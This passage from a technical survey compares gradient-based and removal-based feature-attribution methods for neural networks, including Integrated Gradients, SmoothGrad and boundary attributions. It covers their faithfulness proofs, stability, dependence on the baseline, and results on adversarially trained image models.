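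The results for the other methods largely matched the proofs. Epsilon-LRP coincided with Input×Gradient on the ReLU networks and failed with sigmoid and softplus. DeepLIFT gave results close to IG's on most networks, which makes it a faster substitute there, but it diverged on the LSTM. On the fully connected network for film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every n, so each word's contribution was evidently nearly independent of the others. On the fully connected MNIST network with tanh, Input×Gradient came closer to occlusion than the other gradient-based methods did, which doesn't follow from any of the propositions. The slope at the input must have been close to the average slope for each pixel taken alone.

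On the simpler networks, the methods also correctly identified negative evidence, meaning features whose removal raises the score. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods often got the sign of a pixel's contribution wrong, and their heatmaps were noisy.

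## Proofs about what each kind of attribution is faithful to

Whether an attribution is faithful depends on which changes in the output it should match. In two recent lines of proof, matching the effect of very small changes around the input leads to the gradient, while matching the total change between a baseline and the input leads to Input×Gradient plus a correction.

### Small changes and the gradient

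Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, consider classifiers whose output is a differentiable function of continuous features. If the features change by a small vector h, an attribution φ predicts a change in output of Σᵢ hᵢφᵢ(x). Its error is

e(h) = f(x + h) − f(x) − Σᵢ hᵢφᵢ(x)

They call φ locally quantitatively faithful if e(h)/‖h‖ goes to 0 as h goes to 0, meaning that the error shrinks faster than the step. It isn't enough for the error to go to 0, because this happens for any φ, since a tiny step changes the output very little and every attribution predicts a tiny change.

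The gradient meets this condition by the definition of differentiability, and it is the only attribution that does. Suppose φ also meets it, and change feature i alone by a small amount t. The predictions t·φᵢ and t·∂f/∂xᵢ both differ from the actual change by an amount negligible compared with t, so the difference between them is also negligible compared with t. Dividing by t shows that the gap between φᵢ and ∂f/∂xᵢ is smaller than any positive number, so the two are equal.

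For f(x) = x² at x = 1, the gradient is 2 and the contribution measured from zero is 1. A step of 0.01 raises the output by 0.0201. The gradient predicts 0.02, an error of 1 per cent of the step. The contribution, used as if it were a rate, predicts 0.01, an error of about 100 per cent of the step, and this percentage stays near 100 for smaller steps. Potyka and colleagues prove that, as the step shrinks, the gradient's error becomes negligible next to that of any other attribution. This holds only for steps on which the two predictions differ. If both methods give a feature the same score, their errors are identical when only that feature changes.

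They also prove that an attribution can never have the opposite sign to the gradient if it correctly shows whether a small increase in a feature raises or lowers the output. Contributions often have the opposite sign. One of their examples is an anomaly detector, f(x) = σ(x²), where σ is the logistic function and x is the deviation from a normal value. At x = −0.5 the output is 0.56, and it falls to 0.50 as x rises to 0. The gradient is −0.25, while Input×Gradient gives +0.12 and IG with a zero baseline gives +0.06. The positive scores have the wrong sign for the effect of a small increase in x, but the right sign as contributions, since a deviation of −0.5 raised the output by 0.06 compared with no deviation.

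Potyka and colleagues then tested attributions on logistic regression, where the weights show the true order of the features' effects. They compared the gradient with LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs near the input, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, over all possible orders of adding the features. The table gives the average rank correlation between the weights and each attribution.

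| Dataset | Gradient | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.166 |
| Banknotes | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.073 |
| Breast cancer | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.272 |

The gradient's perfect result is guaranteed, because the gradient of a logistic regression is its weights times a common factor. SHAP estimates contributions, and a feature with a large weight contributes almost nothing when its value is close to the average. The low correlations therefore show mainly that contributions differ from weights. Potyka and colleagues conclude that SHAP can be highly misleading on continuous data, but the correlations support this only for a user who wants rates of change.

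The theorem also applies only where the model is differentiable and the input can change by arbitrarily small amounts. A word is either in a sentence or not, so text doesn't allow such small changes. Potyka and colleagues blame discrete data like this for the gradient's poor reputation in language and vision. A ReLU network isn't differentiable at the borders of its activation regions. Inside a region, the gradient exactly predicts the effect of any change that stays inside it, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum size for the region.

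### Completeness and the input factor

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, start from three axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues had used to justify IG:

- Completeness, for a fixed baseline x′.
- Sensitivity: a feature that never affects the output gets 0. (This is unrelated to Max-Sensitivity.)
- Linearity: the attribution for a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions.

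Completeness and sensitivity alone settle the attribution for any model that uses a single feature. The other features get 0, so that feature gets the whole change in output. For a general model with continuous second derivatives, one can write f near any point x₀ as a constant, plus one linear term per feature, plus a remainder R that holds the curvature. Linearity allows one to attribute each piece separately. The constant gives every feature 0. The linear term for feature i depends on that feature alone, so its whole change, ∂f(x₀)/∂xᵢ · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), goes to feature i. Therefore

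φᵢ(x, f) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x₀)/∂xᵢ + φᵢ(x, R)

With x₀ = x and a zero baseline, the first part is Input×Gradient. For f(x) = x² at x = 1, this part is 2 and the remainder is −1, so they sum to 1, as completeness requires. Input×Gradient alone omits the remainder, so it violates completeness, the axiom that leads to it.

The formula holds for every x₀, including the baseline itself, so the axioms don't favour the slope at the input over the slope anywhere else. The result says something about Input×Gradient only when the remainder is small. Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound the remainder for inputs between 0 and 1:

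‖φ(x, R)‖ ≤ L·d·M / 2

d is the number of features, and M is the largest size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. L limits how much the attributions can change when the model's outputs change slightly. If the model is linear, M is 0 and the attribution is exactly the gradient times the difference between the input and the baseline. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, d/2 is about 75,000, so the bound is weak unless the curvature is tiny.

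IG doesn't satisfy the premise about L. Consider g(x) = 0.01·sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)), whose output never exceeds 0.01 in size. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) its gradient is (10, −10), so IG gives the features 10 and −10, and raising the frequency can make these values arbitrarily large. A direct calculation still bounds the distance between IG and the gradient times (x − x′) by M√d/2 for the same range of inputs. For ReLU networks, Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest applying the theorem to smoothed copies of the network. But the curvature of these copies grows without limit as they approach the sharp corners of the original, and the bound grows with it. The gap between IG and Input×Gradient on Hesse and colleagues' ordinary image classifiers shows that the remainder can be large in practice.

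These axioms also require a baseline. If the attributions had to sum to f(x) with no baseline, the scores for a model that always outputs 5 would have to sum to 5. But the model uses no features, so every score must be 0.

### Two definitions that conflict

The two results don't contradict each other, because their definitions concern different changes.

| | Potyka and colleagues | Taimeskhanov and Garreau |
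|---|---|---|
| Change to explain | Every very small step from x | The whole move from x′ to x |
| Baseline | None | Fixed in advance |
| Premises about the model | Differentiable, continuous features | Continuous second derivatives |
| Result | The gradient and nothing else | (x − x′) times a gradient, plus a remainder that varies by method |

No attribution can meet both definitions on every model. For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, faithfulness to small changes requires a score of 0, while completeness with a zero baseline requires 1. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove more generally that completeness is incompatible with a local version of sensitivity, which requires a score of 0 for any feature that has no effect near the input. They see this as a reason to give up completeness and sensitivity and keep only linearity. Another option is to keep both kinds of score and label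 which is which.

*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) separates two properties that other papers both call faithfulness. Gradient matching measures the squared distance between an attribution w and the gradient. Function matching measures the squared gap between Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ and the score f(x). The pure gradient has zero error on gradient matching by definition. In a ReLU network without biases, it also has zero error on function matching, because f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ. Biases generally break this equality, so the two properties then differ. Tadesse and colleagues add that many published faithfulness metrics reduce to gradient matching in certain settings, for example when the perturbations are Gaussian noise and the metric uses Euclidean distance. Pure gradients have a built-in advantage on any such metric.

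### The attribution that minimises Infidelity

Infidelity covers both kinds of question, depending on the random change I that the user picks. Yeh and colleagues derived the attribution with the lowest possible Infidelity for each choice. Write Δ(I) = f(x) − f(x − I) for the actual drop in output. Infidelity is then the mean squared error of a linear regression that predicts Δ(I) from I, with φ as its coefficients and no intercept. Setting the derivative with respect to φ to zero gives

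E[I Iᵀ] φ = E[I Δ(I)], and so φ* = E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ E[I Δ(I)]

where I Iᵀ is the matrix of all products IᵢIⱼ. The inverse exists if the perturbations vary in every direction. The drop Δ(I) also equals I multiplied by the average gradient on the line from x − I to x, which is the gradient average in IG with x − I as the baseline. The minimiser is therefore a weighted average of these IG slopes over many baselines, which is why Yeh and colleagues describe it as a combination of SmoothGrad and IG.

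When I is small random noise, the minimiser φ* is close to the gradient. Let the components of I be independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Then E[I Iᵀ] is σ² times the identity matrix, so φ* = E[I Δ(I)]/σ². For small σ, Δ(I) is close to Σⱼ Iⱼ·∂f/∂xⱼ. The products IᵢIⱼ average to σ² when i = j and to 0 otherwise, so φ*ᵢ approaches ∂f/∂xᵢ. For larger σ, the minimiser is exactly SmoothGrad with the same σ, by Stein's lemma, a standard identity for the normal distribution. Yeh and colleagues instead derive the gradient using a small step in one feature at a time.

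When the perturbation sets one randomly chosen feature to zero, the regression splits into a separate equation for each feature, xᵢφ*ᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0). The coefficient φ*ᵢ is the change in output per unit of xᵢ, and multiplying it by xᵢ gives the occlusion score.

Moving the whole input to the baseline selects any complete attribution. The change I = x − x′ is always the same, so the matrix has no inverse and only one equation remains:

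Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Every complete attribution has an Infidelity of 0 on this test once the input factor is divided out. This includes IG and DeepLIFT, but also an attribution that gives the whole change to one arbitrary pixel. An Infidelity of 0 therefore doesn't show that an attribution divides the change sensibly among the features.

For a concrete case, take f = x₁²x₂ at x = (2, 3), where the output is 12 and the baseline is zero.

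| Perturbation | Scores with the lowest Infidelity |
|---|---|
| Tiny random noise | Rates of 12 and 4 |
| One feature set to zero at a time | Contributions of 12 and 12 |
| Both features set to zero | Any contributions that sum to 12, such as IG's 8 and 4 |
| Either feature or both, equally often | Contributions of 8 and 8 |

The last test removes the features sometimes singly and sometimes together. Removing either feature or both lowers the output by 12, so even the best attribution for this test has an Infidelity of 16. Yeh and colleagues show that if the test removes random subsets of features, weighted in one particular way, the Shapley values have the lowest Infidelity.

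### Scoring rates and contributions separately

The minimisers show why rates and contributions need separate scores. The basic formula takes a rate, so using a contribution instead counts the input twice. Rescaling the whole map can't correct this because the extra factor xᵢ differs between features. Some later benchmarks still rank both kinds together.

Yeh and colleagues tested attributions with and without the input factor separately. For those without it, they used MNIST and a noisy black baseline as the perturbation. For those with it, they used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and removed square patches from the images. Each cell below gives Infidelity, then Max-Sensitivity, averaged over 50 images. Lower is better for both.

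| Test | Gradient at the input | Same, smoothed | Average gradient (IG) | Same, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no input factor | 4.12 / 0.86 | 1.84 / 0.23 | 2.75 / 0.77 | 1.52 / 0.22 |
| MNIST, with factor | 2.38 / 0.56 | 1.89 / 0.28 | 1.88 / 0.47 | 1.72 / 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, with factor | 15.99 / 1.15 | 13.94 / 1.15 | 16.03 / 1.08 | 15.90 / 0.90 |
| ImageNet, with factor | 0.25 / 1.16 | 0.24 / 0.59 | 0.24 / 0.93 | 0.23 / 0.48 |

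No row compares the plain gradient with IG as people normally use it. The first row omits IG's input factor, and in the other rows "gradient" means Input×Gradient. Within these limits, IG was clearly more faithful on MNIST. The first test also favours IG, because the perturbation takes the image almost to the baseline, and IG averages the gradient along the same path. On the photographs, IG and Input×Gradient had nearly the same Infidelity. Both had much higher Infidelity than the attribution computed to minimise it for square patches, which scored 2.27 on CIFAR-10 against about 16 for both.

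Before measuring Infidelity, Yeh and colleagues scaled each attribution by the factor that gave it the best score, so a map with the right pattern but a total three times too large is not penalised. Before measuring Max-Sensitivity, they scaled each map to length 1. Two maps with nothing in common then differ by about 1.41, so the values near 1.15 on CIFAR-10 mean that changing each pixel by at most 0.1 altered the maps a great deal. They estimated each maximum from 50 random nearby inputs, and a deliberate search would find larger changes.

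Smoothing lowered Infidelity in every row and Max-Sensitivity in all but one, where it stayed the same. Yeh and colleagues prove that a smoothed attribution's Max-Sensitivity is at most the average Max-Sensitivity of the original over the smoothing neighbourhood. For Infidelity they prove

Infidelity of the smoothed map ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average Infidelity of the original nearby

C₁ is small when the model's responses to perturbations vary little across the neighbourhood compared with the attribution's errors. C₂ is small when the errors at neighbouring points have different signs and cancel. Smoothing is guaranteed to help only if the fraction is below 1. (The paper assumes C₁ ≤ 1/√2, but the denominator is positive only if C₁ is below ¼.) Too much smoothing can make an attribution less faithful. As the noise on MNIST increased from 0.1 to 2.0, Max-Sensitivity kept falling, but Infidelity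 fell at first and then rose.

Low curvature limits both the Max-Sensitivity and the Infidelity of the gradient. If the Hessian's size is at most M around the input, Max-Sensitivity within radius r is at most M·r, and Infidelity is at most ½M² times the mean of ‖I‖⁴. Yeh and colleagues argue that adversarial training lowers curvature. On MNIST, Infidelity fell from 2.42 on an ordinary model to 0.36 on an adversarially trained one for Input×Gradient, and from 1.78 to 0.21 for IG. Part of the drop may reflect a flatter model, because even an attribution of all zeros has a lower Infidelity when the output changes less.

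They also checked whether Infidelity agrees with human judgement. They trained one classifier that relied on pictures of birds and frogs and another that relied on captions beside the pictures. Sixteen people then looked at attribution maps and guessed which half of the image the model used. Accuracy was 47 per cent with the gradient, 50 per cent with SmoothGrad, 53 per cent with IG and 88 per cent with the attribution that minimised Infidelity for removing half of the image. Each figure comes from 32 guesses, so IG beat the gradient by two guesses, and neither is distinguishable from chance. The attribution that minimised Infidelity had an advantage because its perturbation matched the participants' task.

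### The cost of the input factor

Multiplying by the input makes an attribution depend on where zero lies on the measurement scale. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested this with two networks that differ only in how they encode the image. The first, a fully connected ReLU network with three layers, classified MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The second received the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black became −1 and white became 0. They adjusted the biases of its first layer to cancel the shift. If m is the shift, each bias changes from b to b − Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ, and the value of the unit stays the same:

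Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ + mᵢ) + b − Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b

All later activations, the predictions and the gradients are therefore identical in the two networks. The plain gradient gave identical maps, but the maps from Input×Gradient, LRP and IG with a zero baseline changed. Input×Gradient always gives a score of 0 to the black background in the first network and to the white strokes of the digit in the second. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it averaged.

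Kindermans and colleagues consider a method unreliable if such a shift alters its maps. A simple reply for IG is that the baseline should move with the data. A vector of zeros is a black image for the first network but a white image for the second, so the two maps describe different comparisons. When they instead used the darkest pixel value in each encoding as the baseline, IG's maps were identical, because the difference x − x′ and the gradients along the line from x′ to x were the same in both networks.

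They then made this fix fail by adding a checkerboard pattern to every image, again with biases that cancelled it. The checkerboard appeared in the maps for every IG baseline they tried, because a uniform dark image no longer corresponds to the original black one. Adding the same checkerboard to the original baseline would restore the invariance, since (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′. IG is therefore invariant to any constant shift if the user knows which input stands for "feature absent" and encodes it the same way as the data. A fixed rule such as "use zeros" or "use the darkest value" doesn't guarantee that. Input×Gradient has no baseline to adjust, unless one replaces x with x − x′.

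Pure gradients avoid this problem but depend on the unit of measurement. If a table records age in months rather than years, the gradient for age becomes twelve times smaller and the feature may drop in the ranking, although the model's predictions are the same. The contribution of age doesn't change, because its value is twelve times larger and offsets the smaller gradient.

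## Geometry: decision boundaries, curvature and stability

Input-contribution methods multiply a slope by the input, so a small change in the input can alter their attributions both directly and by changing the slope. The plain gradient doesn't include the input as a factor, so only a change in slope affects it. The shape of the network's score determines both how fast the slope changes and where the decision boundaries lie.

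### How the input factor affects stability

Write g(x) for the gradient at x, and ⊙ for multiplication feature by feature. When the input moves from x to a nearby point y, Input×Gradient changes by

y⊙g(y) − x⊙g(x) = (y − x)⊙g(y) + x⊙(g(y) − g(x))

The first term is the direct effect of changing the input values. The second is the change in the gradient, multiplied by the old input values. On a linear model with weights w, the gradient is constant, so the second term is zero and the first is (y − x)⊙w. Within radius r, the plain gradient therefore has a Max-Sensitivity of 0, while Input×Gradient has a Max-Sensitivity of r·max|wᵢ|. In the investment example, putting another $1,000 into the first investment raises its contribution by $1,050 but leaves the gradient the same.

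On a nonlinear model, large input values amplify changes in the gradient and values near zero reduce them. An example is f = x₁x₂ at x = (10, 0.1), where the gradient is (x₂, x₁), when we raise one feature at a time by 0.1.

| | Start: (10, 0.1) | Raise x₂: (10, 0.2) | Raise x₁: (10.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Gradient | (0.1, 10) | (0.2, 10) | (0.1, 10.1) |
| Input×Gradient | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (1.01, 1.01) |
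| IG, zero baseline | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (0.505, 0.505) |

Both steps change the gradient by 0.1, but the first changes each Input×Gradient score by 1 and the second by only 0.01. In the first step, the score of x₁ rises because its slope grows by 0.1 at a value of 10, which is the second term of the formula. The score of x₂ rises because its value grows by 0.1 at a slope of 10, which is the first term.

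The larger change is appropriate here, because the model's output doubled. The total of a complete attribution has to change by as much as the output does. With d features, this sets a minimum on how far the attribution moves:

‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ ≥ |f(y) − f(x)| / √d

IG changes by exactly this minimum in both steps. The plain gradient has no such minimum, so comparing raw stability favours it wherever the output changes.

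Scaling every map to length 1, as Yeh and colleagues did before measuring Max-Sensitivity, can reverse the comparison. Input×Gradient then doesn't change at all in the first step, because (1, 1) and (2, 2) point in the same direction, while the rescaled gradient changes by about 0.01.

### Curvature along the path of Integrated Gradients

For IG, write ḡ(x) for the average gradient on the line from the baseline x′ to the input. The same algebra gives

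IG(y) − IG(x) = (y − x)⊙ḡ(y) + (x − x′)⊙(ḡ(y) − ḡ(x))

The lines to x and y start together at the baseline and drift apart. At a fraction α of the way, the distance between them is α‖y − x‖. If f has continuous second derivatives and the step is small, then

ḡ(y) − ḡ(x) ≈ [ ∫₀¹ α·H(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα ] (y − x)

where H is the Hessian. IG therefore averages curvature along the whole path, with more weight near the input, and the weights α add up to ½. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance everywhere on these paths, the average gradient changes by at most λ/2. In the table above, IG's changes are exactly half those of Input×Gradient. But λ has to cover the whole path, so strong curvature halfway to the baseline can make IG unstable at an input where the plain gradient is constant.

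In a ReLU network, IG usually smooths the gradient's jumps at the borders of activation regions, because moving the input only shifts the point where the path crosses a border. For f = ReLU(x − 10), moving x from 10.1 to 9.9 changes the gradient from 1 to 0, Input×Gradient from 10.1 to 0, and IG from 0.1 to 0.

The smoothing fails when a border runs through the baseline, because a small change in the input can move the entire path to the other side. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a two-dimensional network whose score has a ridge. A simple case is f = 1 − |x₁ − x₂|, which ReLUs can compute exactly and whose ridge is the line x₁ = x₂. The two inputs below are 0.014 apart.

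| | x = (1, 0.99) | y = (0.99, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gradient | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| IG, zero baseline | (−1, 0.99) | (0.99, −1) |
| Occlusion, zero baseline | (0.98, 0.99) | (0.99, 0.98) |

Every sign in the IG attribution flips, although the score is the same. In a network without biases, every border between regions passes through the origin, so IG with a zero baseline does no smoothing. This fits the proof that IG equals Input×Gradient on such networks.

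Occlusion barely changes in this example because it depends on the model's scores, not its slopes. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) prove that if a model's score changes by at most L per unit of distance, the same limit holds when any group of features is set to fixed baseline values. An occlusion score is the difference between two such scores, so it changes by at most 2L per unit. ReLU networks satisfy the condition for some L, even though their gradients jump. Gradient-based attributions need a stronger condition for a similar guarantee, a limit on how fast the gradient changes.

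### Activation regions and the nearest boundary

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, judge attributions by how closely they align with vectors perpendicular to the decision boundary, the normal vectors that the title refers to. A linear classifier assigns one label when w·x + b is positive and another when it is negative. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the gradient of w·x + b is w, which is normal to that surface everywhere.

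In a ReLU network, the gradient at x is normal to the hyperplane where the linear function for x's activation region equals zero. If that hyperplane lies outside the region, a different function applies there, so the hyperplane may not be part of the network's decision boundary. Even if it is, another part of the boundary may be closer to x.

For example, let the label depend on the sign of

s = 4 − x₁ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 3) − 5·ReLU(x₂ − 1)

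At (0, 0) both ReLUs are off, so s = 4 − x₁ and the gradient is (−1, 0). This formula would reach zero at x₁ = 4, but the first ReLU switches on at x₁ = 3 and the score starts rising again, so raising x₁ alone never changes the label. The nearest point on the decision boundary is about (0.35, 1.73), at a distance of 1.77, and the gradient there is (−1, −5). The shortest path to the other label is mostly a change in x₂, which has no effect on the score near the origin.

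Wang and colleagues cite adversarial attacks as evidence that real networks behave this way. Attacks that recompute the gradient after each small step typically outperform those that take one large step along the first gradient.

Their Proposition 1 gives a condition under which the gradient is close to the boundary normal. Suppose the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance from x, for all points within a radius δ. Let x* be the nearest boundary point, with ‖x* − x‖ ≤ δ, and let n be the normal vector there. Then

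‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ·‖x* − x‖

A stable gradient or a nearby boundary therefore makes the two vectors similar. The proof takes one step, because Wang and colleagues compute n as the gradient at x*, and the assumption bounds how far that can differ from the gradient at x. This bound can be too loose to be useful. In the example, the gradient changes by 5 over a distance of 1, so λ is 5 and the bound is about 8.8, while the normal has a length of only 5.1.

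With several classes, the gradient of f_c at x* isn't generally normal to the boundary either. The boundary between classes c and j is where their scores are equal, so its normal is the gradient of f_c − f_j, but Wang and colleagues use the gradient of f_c alone. For example, if f_c = x₁ and f_j = x₂, the boundary is the diagonal x₁ = x₂, with normal (1, −1), while the gradient of f_c is (1, 0). These vectors are 45 degrees apart, even though both scores are linear and the gradient is perfectly stable.

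Theorem 1 concerns smoothing. It takes a one-layer network, m(x) = ReLU(w·x), and averages it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let g_σ be the gradient of the smoothed network and suppose that its length is at least some c > 0 at every point within ‖x* − x‖ of x. Then, approximately,

‖g_σ(x) − g_σ(x*)‖ ≤ λ, with λ proportional to 1/σ

More smoothing should therefore bring the gradient at the input closer to the gradient at the boundary. However, the proof replaces the distance to the boundary with a certified radius, a distance within which the label provably cannot change. The boundary may be much further away, so the bound can be too small. In the 2022 version, Wang and colleagues dropped the 1/σ rate and proved only that, for fixed points, a bound on the difference falls as σ grows.

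In the one-layer case, the exact smoothed gradient is Φ(w·x / (σ‖w‖))·w, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This vector always points along w, so smoothing changes only its length. The one-layer case therefore can't show whether smoothing turns a deep network's gradient towards the boundary normal. Wang and colleagues tested this on 500 photographs with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and found that the distance between SmoothGrad at the image and SmoothGrad at the boundary fell as σ rose. However, smoothing can also shorten gradients, which would reduce this distance even if the angle between them stayed the same.

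### Boundary attributions

If the gradient at the input can be a poor guide to the nearest boundary, one can find a boundary point and compute the gradient there. Wang and colleagues define two methods on this basis. The boundary-based saliency map (BSM) is the gradient of the predicted class's score at the nearest boundary point:

BSM(x) = ∂f_c(x*)/∂x*

Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) is ordinary IG with x* as the baseline.

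In the four-term example, BSM is (−1, −5) and BIG is about (0.35, 3.65). The BIG scores sum to 4, the fall in s from the input to the boundary. In a ReLU network, BIG averages the gradients of the regions on the path, weighting each by the length of the path inside it. Wang and colleagues argue that IG from a black image also passes through regions far from the input, whose boundaries may have little to do with the prediction.

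Finding the exact nearest boundary is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Wang and colleagues ran three attacks that search for a small change that alters the label (PGD, AutoPGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack), and kept the successful result closest to the original image. If every attack failed, they used the last point that PGD reached. On ImageNet, the search succeeded for 72.1 per cent of images with an ordinary model and 74.1 per cent with an adversarially trained one. For about a quarter of the ImageNet images, the point they used as the nearest boundary point was therefore not on a boundary. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was at least 98.7 per cent.

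BIG scores also tend to be positive, which affects the method's evaluation. For a linear classifier with x on the positive side, the nearest boundary point is x − t·w for some positive t, so BIG gives feature i a score of t·wᵢ², which is never negative, whatever the sign of the weight. On a deep network, the attacks also move mostly in directions that lower the class score, so most BIG scores should be positive there too.

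### Adversarial training and alignment with the boundary

Models trained to resist adversarial attacks seem to have more interpretable saliency maps, an observation that Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) described as unexplained. They found that the gradients of such models align more closely with the input image. If the gradient were exactly proportional to the input, the plain gradient and Input×Gradient would rank the features by magnitude in the same order, since one would be proportional to x and the other to x². Wang and colleagues propose instead that the maps are more interpretable because adversarial training smooths the decision boundaries, so gradients near an input are closer to the boundary normals.

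The table shows the measured distance between each attribution and its boundary version on ResNet-50 models. It includes AGI, an earlier method that integrates gradients along the curved path of a PGD attack instead of a straight line. The training limits are the largest perturbations used in adversarial training, measured either as the Euclidean length of the whole change or as the change per pixel.

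| Model | Gradient vs BSM | IG vs AGI | IG vs BIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 8.48 | 13.52 | 17.07 |
| ImageNet, length up to 3.0 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet, up to 4/255 per pixel | 2.25 | 1.19 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, up to 8/255 per pixel | 1.61 | 0.86 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 59.96 | 28.20 | 31.22 |
| CIFAR-10, length up to 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.43 | 2.73 |

The distances fell by large factors in every comparison, but Wang and colleagues did not normalise the vectors. Adversarially trained models have smaller gradients, because small input changes move their scores less. If every gradient shrank by a factor of twenty without changing direction, the distances would also shrink by a factor of twenty.

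Wang and colleagues' slides for the paper allow a fairer comparison for the plain gradient because they include the cosine distance between vectors, which doesn't depend on their length. It is 0 for vectors in the same direction and 1 for perpendicular ones.

| Model | Distance from BSM | Cosine distance | Equivalent angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 8.48 | 0.28 | 44° |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 0.41 | 0.13 | 30° |
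| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 59.96 | 0.44 | 56° |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 1.23 | 0.05 | 18° |

Adversarial training brought the direction of the gradient at the input closer to that of the gradient at the boundary. On ImageNet, however, the angle between them shrank by only about a third, while the raw distance between them fell 21-fold, so most of that drop came from shorter gradient vectors. The boundary was also further away on the adversarially trained ImageNet model (2.62 on average, against 0.55), so its gradient kept its direction better over a longer distance.

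The IG figures are harder to interpret because the slides have no cosine distances for IG, and IG and BIG measure contributions from different baselines. A mid-grey image of 224 × 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, lies about 194 units from a black one, while the boundary point of an ordinary model lies about 0.55 units from the image. Even if the average slopes on the two paths were identical, IG would multiply them by much larger numbers than BIG would. The fall from 17.07 to 0.69 therefore doesn't show how much better IG's slopes match those near the boundary. In the 2021 version, Wang and colleagues concluded that ordinary IG on a robust model gives effectively identical explanations to the boundary methods, but unnormalised distances are not enough to establish this.

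### Do boundary-aligned attributions find the object?

Wang and colleagues then checked whether the attributions fell on the object in each image. They computed several scores on 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet images with a human-drawn box around the object. Overlap is the area shared by the box and the pixels with positive attribution, divided by their combined area. Energy is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the box. Positive share is the fraction of the total absolute attribution inside the box that is positive. Each cell gives the result for the ordinary model, then the adversarially trained one. Higher scores are better.

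| Method | Overlap | Energy | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 / 0.34 | 0.55 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.46 / 0.63 | 0.50 / 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.50 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.65 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 0.77 |
| BSM | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
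| AGI | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.88 |
| BIG | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.92 |

On the ordinary model, the input factor made little difference. IG's energy was slightly above the plain gradient's, and Input×Gradient's was slightly below it. These results may be close to chance, because an attribution map with random signs would score 0.33 on overlap and 0.50 on energy and positive share for a box that covers half the image. On the adversarially trained model, energy rose for every method, and all the input-contribution methods scored slightly higher than both pure gradient methods.

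BSM did no better than the plain gradient on either model, so the gradient at the nearest boundary point was not enough to locate the object. BIG did better, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its use of several nearby boundaries. Its high positive share is less informative, because BIG's construction favours positive scores. SmoothGrad matched BIG's energy on the ordinary model, but Wang and colleagues suggest that the two results aren't directly comparable, since SmoothGrad explains a smoothed model that is more robust.

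They also checked, image by image on the ordinary model, whether attributions closer to their boundary versions located the object better. For the plain gradient and BSM, the correlation was 0.40 with overlap and 0.46 with energy. The corresponding correlations were 0.35 and 0.30 for IG and BIG, and 0.24 and 0.25 for IG and AGI. Correlations with positive share and with a measure of how concentrated the map was ranged from −0.19 to 0.20. The distances were again unnormalised, so the correlations may partly reflect the size of the gradient.

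A bounding box shows where a person sees the object, but the network may also use the background. Another test checked the network directly, though only on one photograph of a black dog and a white dog, which the model classified as "Labrador retriever". IG with a black baseline gave the white dog a large part of the credit, while BIG gave most of it to the black dog. Removing the black dog changed the prediction to "English foxhound", and removing the white dog left it unchanged.

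### Explaining the label or the score

For a linear binary classifier, Wang and colleagues claim that the boundary's normal vector is the only vector that faithfully explains the classification. Whether this is true depends on what one wants to explain. The normal is the direction that changes the label most efficiently, but it doesn't determine the score. Two models with scores s and s³ assign the same labels and have the same boundary, because s and s³ have the same sign everywhere. Their scores can still respond very differently to a small change in the input: at s = 4, the gradient of s³ is 48 times the gradient of s.

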